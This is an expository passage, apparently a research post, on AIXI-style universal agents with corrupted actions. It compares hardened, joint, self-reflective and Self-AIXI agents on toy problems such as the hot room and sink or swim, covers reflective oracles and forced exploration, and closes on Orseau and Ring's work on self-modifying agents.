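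Some universal agents have stronger guarantees. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI, which predicts the long-run reward of each action directly instead of modelling the environment. They prove that AIQI eventually acts within ε of the best possible policy if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. The equivalence theorem covers every deterministic policy, which suggests that such guarantees could carry over to corrupted agents if one first showed that they hold in ν_f and then hardened the agent. However, agents with such guarantees often explore at random, and random choices cannot be recomputed from the percepts alone. The designer would need to fix the random numbers in advance and protect them.

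### Would it drop the anvil?

In *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, Wyeth argues informally that this version of AIXI "seems to solve the anvil problem in practice." Engineers first give AIXI a good deal of data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware in small, reversible ways. Because the effects of the tampering follow physical laws, AIXI shifts its weight towards environments ν_f in which ν describes the physics of the world and f describes the physics of its processor. Such an f needs few extra bits because it reuses laws that ν already contains. AIXI would then predict that a falling anvil could corrupt it permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever, and would prefer to avoid it.

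The theorem supports the first half of this argument. The demonstrations that made ordinary AIXI overconfident now have the desired effect, because hardened AIXI interprets each accident as a failure of something it intended. It treats an anvil on the processor like any other event that permanently breaks the controls. The anvil problem becomes a case of the more familiar problem of avoiding a fatal trap without having fallen into it.

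The second half depends on how AIXI generalises from small faults to total destruction, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the robot has experienced only magnets, a rule about magnets is shorter than a theory of its processor, and the rule implies nothing about anvils. Varied tampering should help, because once the robot has experienced magnets, heat, low voltage and loose wires, one physical account of them all may well be shorter than a list of separate rules. Adding a special exception for anvils would make that account longer, and ten extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of about a thousand.

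The robot can be far from certain that the anvil would end all reward and still choose not to drop it. In the earlier calculation, a 1% chance of a reward of 1 forever made dropping the anvil worth 0.703, slightly more than the 0.7 of the robot's present life. Suppose a fraction q of the remaining 99% goes to hypotheses in which the anvil ends all reward. The value of dropping it is then 0.703 − 0.693q, which is below 0.7 once q exceeds about 0.4%. Even if the robot gave the hypothesis of endless reward a 10% chance, a q of 5% would be enough to make dropping the anvil the worse choice. A moderately successful generalisation would therefore protect the robot, and it is hard to see how well-chosen tampering could leave q so low.

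These figures assume that destruction means a reward of 0, which is a convention in AIXI theory and not something the robot can observe. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether a hypothesis that stops predicting percepts describes the agent's death or only ignorance about what comes next. If it is only ignorance, the designer must decide how much an unknown future is worth, and a high value could make the anvil attractive again.

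Before anyone has tampered with hardened AIXI, it has no evidence about its processor and may be as reckless as ordinary AIXI. Wyeth accepts that it would need some guidance early on, and he limits his argument to the case where engineers have built a very good approximation of AIXI. He also thinks that hardened AIXI may be able to learn about its own embeddedness only through effects on its performance, not by observing that computers exist. He isn't certain of this and knows of no case where it would cause a practical problem.

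## Agents that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI replaces each "break" in its record with the "clean" it would have chosen. An agent can instead leave the record unchanged and use it to predict its own actions. After ten visits to the hot room, recorded as six "clean" and four "break", it can conclude that it breaks things there about 40% of the time, whatever it intends to do.

AIXI cannot reason like this unless we change its beliefs to assign probabilities to actions as well as percepts, and change its planning to use those probabilities.

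### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to change the beliefs is to treat the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… as one sequence and predict all of it. Each hypothesis is then a program that produces both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. If ρ is its mixture over these hypotheses, its probability for the next percept is

ρ(eₜ | history, aₜ) = ρ(history, aₜ, eₜ) / ρ(history, aₜ)

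Under ρ, actions are evidence. When the robot executes "break", every hypothesis that had predicted "break" gains weight, before any percept arrives.

Joint AIXI still plans sequentially, so it takes the maximum at each later move. Even if it had learned its own 40% error rate perfectly, it would value the hot room at 1 and go in. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI to answer the more basic question of whether an agent with such beliefs learns its environment at all. Researchers had usually assumed that it would not, but nobody had proved this.

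The hypotheses in ρ are those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The choices of an agent that plans optimally with ρ are harder to compute than these probabilities, so the process that generates the history is not among the hypotheses. The learning problem is therefore not realisable, and the usual guarantees do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them and analyse the worst case.

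Their simple test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. Adapting an earlier result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they prove that for some sequences of actions ρ never properly learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least a fixed margin infinitely often. Multiplying infinitely many factors of, say, 0.9 or less gives zero, so the probability that ρ assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero.

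AIXI's mixture ξ does not have this problem. If the copying environment has a 10-bit program, it starts with a weight of about 0.001, and since it predicts every reward correctly, ξ never gives the run of rewards a probability below that weight. One mixture dominates another if its probabilities are always at least some fixed fraction of the other's. The copying environment shows that joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate ξ. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps only the percept predictions of each joint hypothesis and updates the weights on percepts alone. This mixture does dominate ξ, so the problem comes from using actions as evidence.

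Wyeth and Hutter also have a positive result for the normalised mixture. The probabilities that ρ gives to the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1, as they do in AIXI's hypotheses about its own death, and normalising rescales them to add up to 1. With the normalised mixture, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment among AIXI's hypotheses, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open.

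The two results together show that, in the copying environment, the unnormalised agent's missing probability goes to there being no next percept. Normalising would not repair the prediction if that probability had gone to the wrong reward. For example, if ρ gives the correct reward probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, the normalised probability of the correct one is 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. The unnormalised agent therefore continues to assign probability to its history ending at the next step, but it does not come to believe that action 1 earns 0.

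This failure may never occur in practice. The bad action sequences are all uncomputable, while the best policy in the copying environment is to choose 1 every time, which is trivial to compute. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a bad sequence on its own.

### Getting the agent into its own hypotheses

We would not need to consider worst cases if the problem were realisable, meaning that the mixture gives the true process a positive starting weight w. The mixture's probability for any history would then be at least w times the true one, so its predictions of the entire future would converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Meulemans and colleagues apply this classical theorem to mixtures over actions and percepts together. The theorem holds for any policy, including one that radiation has corrupted, provided that the hypotheses include the combination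 of the corrupted policy and the environment.

Adding the agent's policy to the list may not be enough, because this changes the mixture, and the best policy for the new mixture may be one that is also missing from the list. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two agents that try to model each other.

Stronger hypotheses do not let the agent include itself among them either. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program ever stops. With a powerful enough oracle, the hypotheses could include AIXI, but an agent that planned optimally over those hypotheses would need an even more powerful oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that this happens even to a pure predictor with no actions to choose. Whatever deterministic oracle the hypotheses use, it is not enough to compute the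 best predictor's forecasts.

A reflective oracle avoids the climb by answering questions about machines that use the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced the idea in *Reflective Oracles* to model players who reason about one another, and suggested that it could also describe a predictor embedded in the environment it predicts. Each question is whether a given machine, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given threshold p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

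The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the machine would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may toss a coin.

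Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle picks a number between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every question as if that were the probability of a 1. Every hypothesis then assigns probabilities that add up to 1, which removes the missing probability that caused problems for joint AIXI. A machine can find the chosen number to within about a thousandth in ten questions by repeated halving, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

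No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a program can approximate one by revising its answers indefinitely, although it can never determine how close they are. They also show that reflective oracles cannot decide in general whether a program halts, because the random answers remove too much information.

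The oracle also lets a machine act as a planner, since the machine can turn a choice between two actions into a question the oracle can answer. To compare the safe room, worth 0.7, with the hot room, worth 0.6, the planner asks about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55. It asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2, which it does, so the safe room is better. If the rooms had equal value, the oracle might answer at random, and the planner would then pick a room at random without losing any value.

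The mixture over all such machines can run on one of them, and so can an agent that plans with the mixture, which makes the agent one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give the fullest proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and use it to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

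Reflective oracles help even when the actions come from outside the hypotheses. Kusum proves that the new mixture learns the copying rule for every sequence of actions. The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that predicts each reward by copying the action and predicts each action as the mixture does. This hypothesis exists with a reflective oracle, but not in the ordinary mixture, whose forecasts are too hard for its own hypotheses to compute.

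If the hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the mixture gives the correct rewards a combined probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however long the run. Each time it gives the correct reward a probability of 1/2 or less, the combined probability at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times in the agent's life. Kusum proves a similar result for rules that involve chance. An agent with this mixture can therefore learn how the world responds to its executed actions even if an unusual fault makes those actions unpredictable. But it also has to predict the actions to stay out of the hot room.

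### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines this mixture with one-step planning. Let ρ now stand for the reflective-oracle mixture over whole histories. After each history, the agent selects the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) = (1 − γ) × the expected value under ρ of (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …), given the history and a

The expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as its percepts. If ρ predicts that the agent will misbehave in some room, the expected rewards from entering it are lower, and no further adjustment is needed.

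The first part of Wyeth's two-part result on corruption assumes that machines with access to the reflective oracle can compute the environment ν, the policy π and the corruption function f. The hypotheses then include the corrupted policy f∘π acting in ν, so ρ learns to predict the histories that the agent actually produces.

The second part adds an assumption about f. Whatever the history and the intended action, every action must have at least some fixed chance δ, greater than zero, of being the one that takes place. The agent's estimates then converge to the true values:

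Q(a) → the true value of executing a now and following f∘π afterwards

This holds for every action a, including those the policy would not select. When π is the policy of self-reflective AIXI itself, the agent eventually selects an action whose value is within any chosen ε of the best. "Best" here means best given the agent's later behaviour, including its mistakes.

The minimum chance δ is necessary because the convergence theorem covers only what the agent experiences. Suppose ρ's probabilities for future events are all within 0.001 of the true ones. Conditioning on an action with probability δ can increase the error to as much as 2 × 0.001/δ. This bound is 0.02 for an action that occurs 10% of the time. For one that occurs 0.1% of the time, it is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Wyeth admits that the assumption amounts to "smuggling in a free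 exploration rate".

The radiation room as described so far does not meet this condition. Each action has at least a 0.4 chance of being taken in the hot room, but f does not change the robot's choice in the corridor. An unlucky run of accidents in a room with weak radiation could then make the robot avoid that room permanently. If the robot also had a 1% chance of going through the wrong door, it would occasionally return by accident and correct its estimate.

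### The hot room and its variants

Self-reflective AIXI enters the hot room at first if it expects to behave well there. Suppose one of its initial hypotheses is that it executes "clean" 99% of the time in that room, and another is that it does so only 60% of the time. Ten typical visits multiply the odds of the second hypothesis by about 127,000, the same factor as for hardened AIXI, but the evidence comes from the recorded actions instead of the rewards.

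The robot then predicts that it will break something on 40% of its visits. In the corridor, it values entering the hot room at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and chooses the safe room, which is worth 0.7. If it is ever in the hot room again, it selects "clean", because executing "clean" is worth 1 and executing "break" is worth 0.

In the hot room it therefore compares the values of executed actions, although it controls only the selection. Wyeth notes that this still gives the right choice in noisy situations. With n actions, and a probability δ for each unintended one, selecting a is worth

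(1 − nδ) × Q(a) + δ × (the sum of Q over all n actions)

The second term is the same whichever action the agent selects. As long as δ is below 1/n, the first term is largest for the action with the highest Q, so the agent should select that action. In the hot room, n is 2 and δ is 0.4, so "clean" is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 and "break" is worth 0.4. If δ is 1/n, the first term is zero and the agent has no control, so every selection is equally good.

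In the room that always swaps the two actions, δ is 1 and the factor 1 − nδ becomes −1, which reverses the order. The robot selects "clean", executes "break" and earns 0. It soon predicts this accurately, values the room at 0 and takes the safe room. It never discovers that it could earn 1 by selecting "break", because neither its record nor its hypotheses include the action it selected. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should identify which action we want, supposing we have control.

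An exact swap also violates the theorem's second assumption, since the intended action never takes place. But a room that swaps the actions 95% of the time satisfies it, with δ equal to 0.05. The robot's values then converge as the theorem guarantees, but it still selects "clean", which earns 0.05 on average, when selecting "break" would earn 0.95. The guarantee covers only the value of executing an action, so it does not imply that the robot makes the best selection.

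Faults that affect some actions more than others cause the same difficulty, and they seem more likely than a perfect swap. Suppose the hot room offers a third action, "inspect", which earns 0.8 and is never disturbed by radiation. The best plan is to enter and inspect. Self-reflective AIXI would select "clean" once inside, because a successful "clean" is worth 1. It predicts this choice, so it values the room at 0.6 and stays out. Hardened AIXI learns that intending "clean" earns 0.6 and intending "inspect" earns 0.8, so it enters and inspects.

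| Hot room | Ordinary AIXI | Hardened AIXI | Self-reflective AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the action 40% of the time | Enters and earns 0.6 | Stays out and earns 0.7 | Stays out and earns 0.7 |
| The same, with "inspect" available | Enters and earns 0.6 | Enters, inspects and earns 0.8 | Stays out and earns 0.7 |
| Always swaps the actions | Enters and earns 0 | Earns 1 if it has tried intending "break" | Stays out and earns 0.7 |

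These figures are for agents that have already learned how the rooms work. Hardened AIXI does as well as self-reflective AIXI in the first case and can do better in the other two, but self-reflective AIXI has some practical advantages. It reads its past actions from the record, so it doesn't need a camera to distinguish radiation that switches its action from a cleaning method that fails. It also doesn't need to recompute old decisions, so it won't mistake its earlier errors for tampering if it gets a faster processor. An approximation of self-reflective AIXI only has to predict how often it goes wrong in a room, which it can do without knowing whether radiation or hasty planning is the cause.

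Self-reflective AIXI needs an accurate memory of both its executed actions and its percepts, whereas hardened AIXI needs only the percepts.

### Separate and joint beliefs

Self-AIXI, the one-step planner that Catt and colleagues introduced, keeps separate beliefs about policies and environments. It updates its beliefs about policies on actions and its beliefs about environments on percepts. It would still pass the basic test. After four entries of "break" in ten visits, the policy mixture would assign "break" a probability of 40%, so Self-AIXI would stay out of the hot room.

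Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI's policy was in its own class of policies, and gave no example of a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues have both shown that reflective oracles provide such a class. In practice, self-prediction can work without this guarantee. Catt and colleagues compared approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two, though none of these tests involved corrupted actions.

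The division matters when evidence about the agent comes from outside it. Suppose the robot has never entered the hot room but has watched other robots of the same model malfunction there. With a joint mixture, this evidence increases the weight of universes in which radiation disturbs every such processor, including the robot's own. In Self-AIXI, what happens to other robots is a percept, so it changes the weights of environments but not the weights of policies.

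Self-AIXI can still learn the lesson indirectly, because a policy may depend on past percepts. One policy in its class executes "break" about as often as the other robots did, and this policy's predictions change with new observations even though its weight does not. Wyeth shows that when both parts use reflective-oracle mixtures, the divided beliefs and the joint beliefs assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. The choice between them affects how fast the agent learns, but neither assigns zero probability to a history that has positive probability under the other. According to Wyeth, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

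Meulemans and colleagues consider the difference more important. They prove that a simplicity prior over whole universes always links the agent to its surroundings. For example, if a policy and an environment each take 100 bits to describe but share 90 bits, describing both takes about 110 bits instead of 200. The joint prior gives that pair about 2⁹⁰ times the weight that separate priors would. This is compatible with Wyeth's constant factor, which concerns the total probability of a history, not the weight of any single hypothesis.

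### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues arrived at joint beliefs while studying groups of learning agents, because they wanted agents that could predict others who were predicting them. An agent with joint beliefs can reason that similar agents behave similarly, so its own choice is evidence about theirs. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to match its move, and it cooperates because mutual cooperation gives a higher reward than mutual defection.

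The Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence framework includes a one-step planner that, when given a reflective oracle, works the same way as self-reflective AIXI. The framework also includes an alternative oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the predictions of one particular mixture. The hypotheses in this mixture can query the same inductor. Programs that never finish add nothing to the mixture, whereas a reflective oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily. However, all agents that use the inductor must share the same starting weights, and a machine may query it only a limited number of times per output, so the agents can plan only approximately and over a finite number of steps.

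Treating its own action as evidence can mislead an agent that assigns some probability to being damaged. Suppose the robot gives a 1% chance to its processor already being faulty. A faulty robot would enter a certain room half the time and earn 0.2 there, while a sound robot would enter it 1% of the time and earn 0.9. Based on the 1% estimate, the room is worth about 0.89. But when the robot considers entering, it must condition on that action, which a faulty robot is 50 times likelier to take. The probability that it is faulty rises to 34%, the value of the room falls to about 0.67, and the robot takes the safe room instead. Staying out does not repair a faulty processor, and it prevents the robot from learning that the room was fine.

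Meulemans and colleagues warn of traps like this one, in which an agent treats any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Wyeth raises a related open question about what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero, as it might if the agent read its own source code. The fixed minimum chance δ would get the robot out of the trap, because it would occasionally enter the room by accident and see that nothing was wrong.

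Meulemans and colleagues also study planners that look further ahead, where their aims conflict with protection against corruption. A two-step planner in the corridor takes the maximum over both its choice of room and its first action inside. Even if it correctly predicts that it breaks things 40% of the time, it goes into the hot room because its calculation uses the 1 it would earn by cleaning. Any planner that takes the maximum over two or more actions does the same. Meulemans and colleagues let the number of planned steps grow without limit to guarantee that their agents end up planning almost optimally without a further assumption that is hard to verify. This brings back AIXI's mistake in the hot room.

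## The cost of doubting one's future choices

A robot in the corridor is right to doubt its future choices, because radiation switches its actions in the hot room. But a one-step planner can have the same doubt when nothing is wrong with it. It then rejects plans that it would have carried out, as the doubtful robot did when it went back to its dock instead of driving to the tank. A sequential planner avoids this mistake but can't foresee corruption.

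### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. It can easily swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

The original example has no numbers, so suppose that staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. A one-step planner that predicts it will swim with probability p values jumping at p, so it jumps only if p is above 0.5. A sequential planner takes the maximum over both moves, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps.

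| What the robot would do in the water | Sequential planner | One-step planner that expects to swim 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Swim every time | Jumps and gets 1 | Stays and gets 0.5 |
| Swim 40% of the time, because cold water disturbs its processor | Jumps and gets 0.4 on average | Stays and gets 0.5 |

In the first row, the one-step planner is wrong about what it would do in the water. If someone pushed it in, it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking and choose to swim. But it never enters the water, so it never finds this out.

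Wyeth compares this to the way AIXI can avoid a place forever because it suspects an inescapable trap there. He finds the new case more jarring, since a designer could have made the agent trust itself by having it plan sequentially. The two-step planner that Meulemans and colleagues describe, for example, would jump, but it would also walk into the hot room. Telling the robot that it will swim doesn't solve the problem either, because in the second row that would be false. The robot needs accurate predictions about choices it has never had to make.

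### A parallel in ethics

Philosophers have a parallel debate about people. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, describe Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than leaving the job to someone less qualified. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he should decline, because what he should do now depends on what he would actually do later. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best course open to him. They object that, under actualism, his own laziness excuses him from a duty.

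A one-step planner chooses like an actualist and a sequential planner like a possibilist, but the parallel is not exact. The professor correctly predicts that he would fail, and he would fail by choice. The robot on the island predicts a failure that would not happen, so even an actualist would tell it to jump. In the hot room the robot really would fail, but not by choice. Possibilists consider only what an agent can do, and the robot cannot ensure that it cleans, so they too would tell it to stay out. The two schools can therefore agree about both robots. The robot's difficulty is working out which situation it is in.

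### The self-trust theorem

In July 2025 Wyeth published a theorem that would have given self-reflective AIXI, his one-step planner, the main advantage of sequential planning as well. As before, let ρ be the agent's mixture over whole histories, ν the true environment and π the agent's own policy. Write ν^π(h) for the probability of history h when π acts in ν. The theorem requires that, for every history h,

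ρ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) × ν^π(h)

Roughly, the agent gives at least 1 − δ weight to the hypothesis that it is in ν and will keep following its own policy. Here δ measures the agent's doubt, whereas in the earlier result on corruption it was the minimum probability of each action. According to the theorem, if ν is deterministic, then for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 small enough that the agent's value is within ε of the best possible.

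The idea comes from the case where the agent has no doubt and correctly predicts what it would choose after every history, including histories it would never produce. It knows it would swim if it were in the water, so jumping is worth 1, and it jumps. The same reasoning works backwards through a plan of any length. The last choice is the best one available, the choice before it is the best one given the last, and so on. Wyeth expected a little doubt to make only a little difference.

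The theorem would have been useful because its condition is weak. The agent only has to believe that it will probably make its later choices by the same one-step rule, not that those choices will be good. The remaining weight of δ can go to hypotheses about corruption, so an agent with faulty hardware could still learn about the fault.

Wyeth also argued that this self-trust would last. If the environment is deterministic, the true hypothesis predicts every percept with certainty, so no percept can lower its weight. The agent's own actions can lower its weight only when the agent breaks a tie at random, which never happens if there is always a single best action.

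Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is "currently broken" and that he doesn't think it is true as stated. Sink or swim provides a counterexample.

### Why less doubt does not help

Suppose the robot's mixture contains two hypotheses. The first, with weight 1 − δ, is that the robot follows its own policy, which is to stay on the island, and to swim if it is ever in the water. The second, with weight δ, is that the robot jumps and then sinks with probability 0.99.

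To work out the value of jumping, the robot conditions on the fact that it jumps. The first hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0, so it loses all its weight:

weight of the second hypothesis, given a jump = (δ × 1) / ((1 − δ) × 0 + δ × 1) = 1

Jumping is therefore worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, so the robot stays, as the first hypothesis predicted. The robot is almost certain of its own policy and is right about it, but it gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. δ cancels out of the calculation, so the result is the same however small δ is. The theorem therefore fails for every ε below 0.5.

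More experience doesn't help either. If the second hypothesis instead says that the robot jumps on any given day with probability 1/2, each day on the island halves the odds of this hypothesis. If δ starts at 0.1, it falls to about one in ten million after 20 days. But jumping is still worth only 0.01, because the second hypothesis is the only one in which the robot ever jumps. The robot's self-trust lasts, as Wyeth argued it would, but doesn't affect the decision.

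The error in the proof is in its first lemma, which is meant to show that the agent never greatly underestimates an action. The lemma splits an action's value into two parts, giving weight 1 − δ to its value under the agent's own policy and weight δ to its value under everything else. It then expands the first part into a series of best choices. Wyeth locates the gap in this expansion, because the agent's values for actions outside its policy can be too low. In the example, the split is already wrong. It would make jumping worth almost 1, but it uses the weights from before the robot conditions on jumping, and these change to 0 and 1 afterwards.

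Wyeth and colleagues point out a similar slip in the paper that introduced Self-AIXI, the one-step planner with separate mixtures over policies and environments. One of its formulas averages over policies without first updating their weights on the action being considered. They think this was unintended and note that it would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist, which ignores what its present action reveals about itself. With that formula the robot would jump, because the policy that swims would keep its weight of 1 − δ. However, its choice would then depend on untested starting weights. If it had given 90% of the weight to a policy that stays on the island but would sink in the water, nothing that happened on the island would correct those weights.

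A weaker version of the theorem may be salvageable. The example has a second solution, in which the robot's policy is to jump and swim. The first hypothesis then predicts the jump and keeps its weight, so jumping is worth at least 1 − δ and the robot jumps. Both policies are self-confirming, and the theorem fails because its condition doesn't exclude the worse one. Wyeth suggests that "cooperative" oracles, which are reflective oracles chosen to lead to good outcomes, might repair the theorem, but he has not proved this. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, he describes his theory of one-step planning as unfinished.

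### The off-policy assumption in the Self-AIXI paper

Catt and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, on average over the histories it produces. Once Self-AIXI predicts its own actions well, each choice it makes is nearly the best, given the later choices it predicts. But the robot on the island also makes the best choice given its predictions, and still gets only half of what it could.

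To rule out such cases, Catt and colleagues add an assumption. Call the difference between the best possible value and a policy's value the policy's shortfall. They assume that, on average,

the largest shortfall after any next action ≤ (1 + α) × the shortfall after the agent's own next action

where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. If each single choice then loses less than β, the total shortfall is less than β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, that is about 18β, so the total shortfall tends to zero as the single losses do.

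The assumption means the agent would not do much worse after an action it avoids than after one it takes. The proof applies this assumption to the policy the agent predicts, and sink or swim violates it for that policy. The robot's predicted shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after staying and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 after jumping. The second is almost twice the first, but with γ = 0.9 the assumption allows a ratio of at most 1.11.

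The published paper calls a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy", while Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy". Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition apart from some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, since it amounts to knowing that you would swim when you have never jumped. Wyeth and colleagues add that nobody has shown the condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The conjecture looks optimistic in light of sink or swim, which involves only two choices in a row, although whether Self-AIXI would get stuck there depends on its starting weights.

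Another theorem in the Self-AIXI paper has a similar weakness. It states that if some policy can learn to act optimally throughout a class of environments, Self-AIXI will too. But it assumes that, after every history, Self-AIXI's predicted policy does almost as well as the policy that learns. Catt and colleagues leave open whether any interesting classes satisfy this assumption.

### Forced exploration

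Kim and Lee avoid the off-policy assumption by changing the agent. With probability 1 − τ, their version of Self-AIXI takes the action it considers best. Otherwise it picks one of the n actions uniformly at random, so every action always has a probability of at least τ/n.

This in effect removes the division by zero that kept the robot on the island. If τ is 0.02 and there are two actions, a robot that prefers staying will jump 1% of the time, and once in the water it will swim 99% of the time. If the first hypothesis describes this policy, that hypothesis now keeps some of its weight when the robot considers jumping.

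| Doubt δ | Value of jumping without exploration | Value of jumping with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

For example, when δ is 0.001, the first hypothesis gives about ten times as much probability to a jump as the second does, after allowing for their weights. Given a jump, the first therefore has a weight of about 91%, and jumping is worth 0.91 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.90. The robot jumps on purpose once δ is below about 1%. Evidence that it follows its own policy now raises the value of jumping by reducing δ.

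Kim and Lee's proof extends this to longer plans:

1. The agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This requires the true environment to be among its hypotheses about environments, and its own policy to be among its hypotheses about policies.
2. Any plan of m actions has a probability of at least (τ/n)^m, even if the agent has no wish to follow it. Conditioning on the plan can therefore increase the average prediction error only by a limited factor. As the error tends to zero, the agent's values become accurate along such plans too.
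3. Each of the agent's choices is then nearly the best given its later ones, both on its usual path and along these plans.
4. The agent's shortfall is at most the loss from its present choice plus γ times the expected shortfall one step along a suitable plan. Applying this L times leaves a remainder of at most γ^L, which is small when L is large.

With probability 1, the shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε if τ is small enough. Kim and Lee replace an assumption about how the agent would behave off-policy with random exploration, which a designer can build in. The assumptions in the first step remain, but reflective oracles can satisfy them. AIXI has no guarantee this strong. Kim and Lee note that Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can have one in general environments when ε is below 1/4.

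The guarantee concerns only the long run, and the proof gives no useful estimate of how long that is. The constants Kim and Lee use for their own agent, AIQI, require τ to be at most 0.001 and plans of about 38 steps when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. If there are two actions, such a plan could have a probability as low as 0.0005³⁸, or about 10⁻¹²⁵, and the prediction error would have to be even smaller. Sink or swim requires a plan of only two steps, so a robot could learn to cross much sooner than these figures suggest.

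Exploration is also dangerous. With τ = 0.02, the robot sinks by accident on 1% of its swims. If sinking is permanent and the robot swims once a day, it has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 days. Sinking doesn't violate the theorem, because the guarantee is relative to the best policy from the robot's present position, and no policy can earn any reward after the robot has sunk. Catt and colleagues pointed to earlier work showing that agents with stronger kinds of long-run optimality are certain to die where death is possible, and settled for a guarantee in expectation instead.

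An exploring robot keeps most of its protection against corruption. Once it has learned how it behaves in the hot room, it goes in only when it explores. If it explores on 1% of visits, it loses an average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per visit. Exploration also gives the robot a minimum chance of entering each room, which Wyeth's earlier convergence result requires.

Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't apply inside the hot room, because it assumes that the agent's own policy produces the executed actions. The third step of the proof fails there, since the best action is worth 1 but a robot that selects it gets only 0.6 on average. The theorem is meant to show that a self-predicting agent does nearly as well as possible when its hardware works, so this failure isn't a defect in it.

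Forced exploration may not help if the agent learns from a record that someone else produced. Kim and Lee use a problem much like sink or swim to prove this for AIQI, which predicts the long-run reward of each action directly. In a two-step version, a robot that stays gets 0.3, one that jumps and swims gets 1, and one that jumps and sinks gets 0. The record comes from a predecessor that swam after only 15% of its jumps. AIQI learns that jumping is worth 0.15, so it prefers to stay. AIXI would use the same record only to learn the rewards, and would jump and swim. A robot that inherits a damaged machine's log could therefore keep predicting that machine's mistakes until it had added enough of its own actions to the log.

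## When memory and code can be rewritten

A robot that inherits a damaged machine's log may itself be undamaged, but radiation can also change the log a robot is still keeping or the program that reads it. Hardened AIXI needs an intact record of its percepts, and every agent described so far needs an intact program to plan with. A single corruption function f can't describe such faults for every agent, so these faults need separate models.

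Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied this deeper corruption in four papers from 2011 and 2012 that gradually move an AIXI-like agent into its environment. The papers propose ways to state the problem, prove that agents can't do some things, and argue informally about how various agents would behave. They don't prove that any agent is robust. Later work by Tom Everitt, Hutter and others comes closer to proving this, but only for changes that the agent can foresee.

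### Code that can change

Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) starts with an agent that can rewrite its own code, in an environment that can read the code but not change it. The environment can therefore reward the agent for having particular code. In the Simpleton Gambit, it offers the agent more reward than the agent could get in any other way, but only if the agent turns itself into a program that always takes the same default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, an agent that maximises utility accepts a genuine offer, but does very badly if it accepts a false one by mistake.

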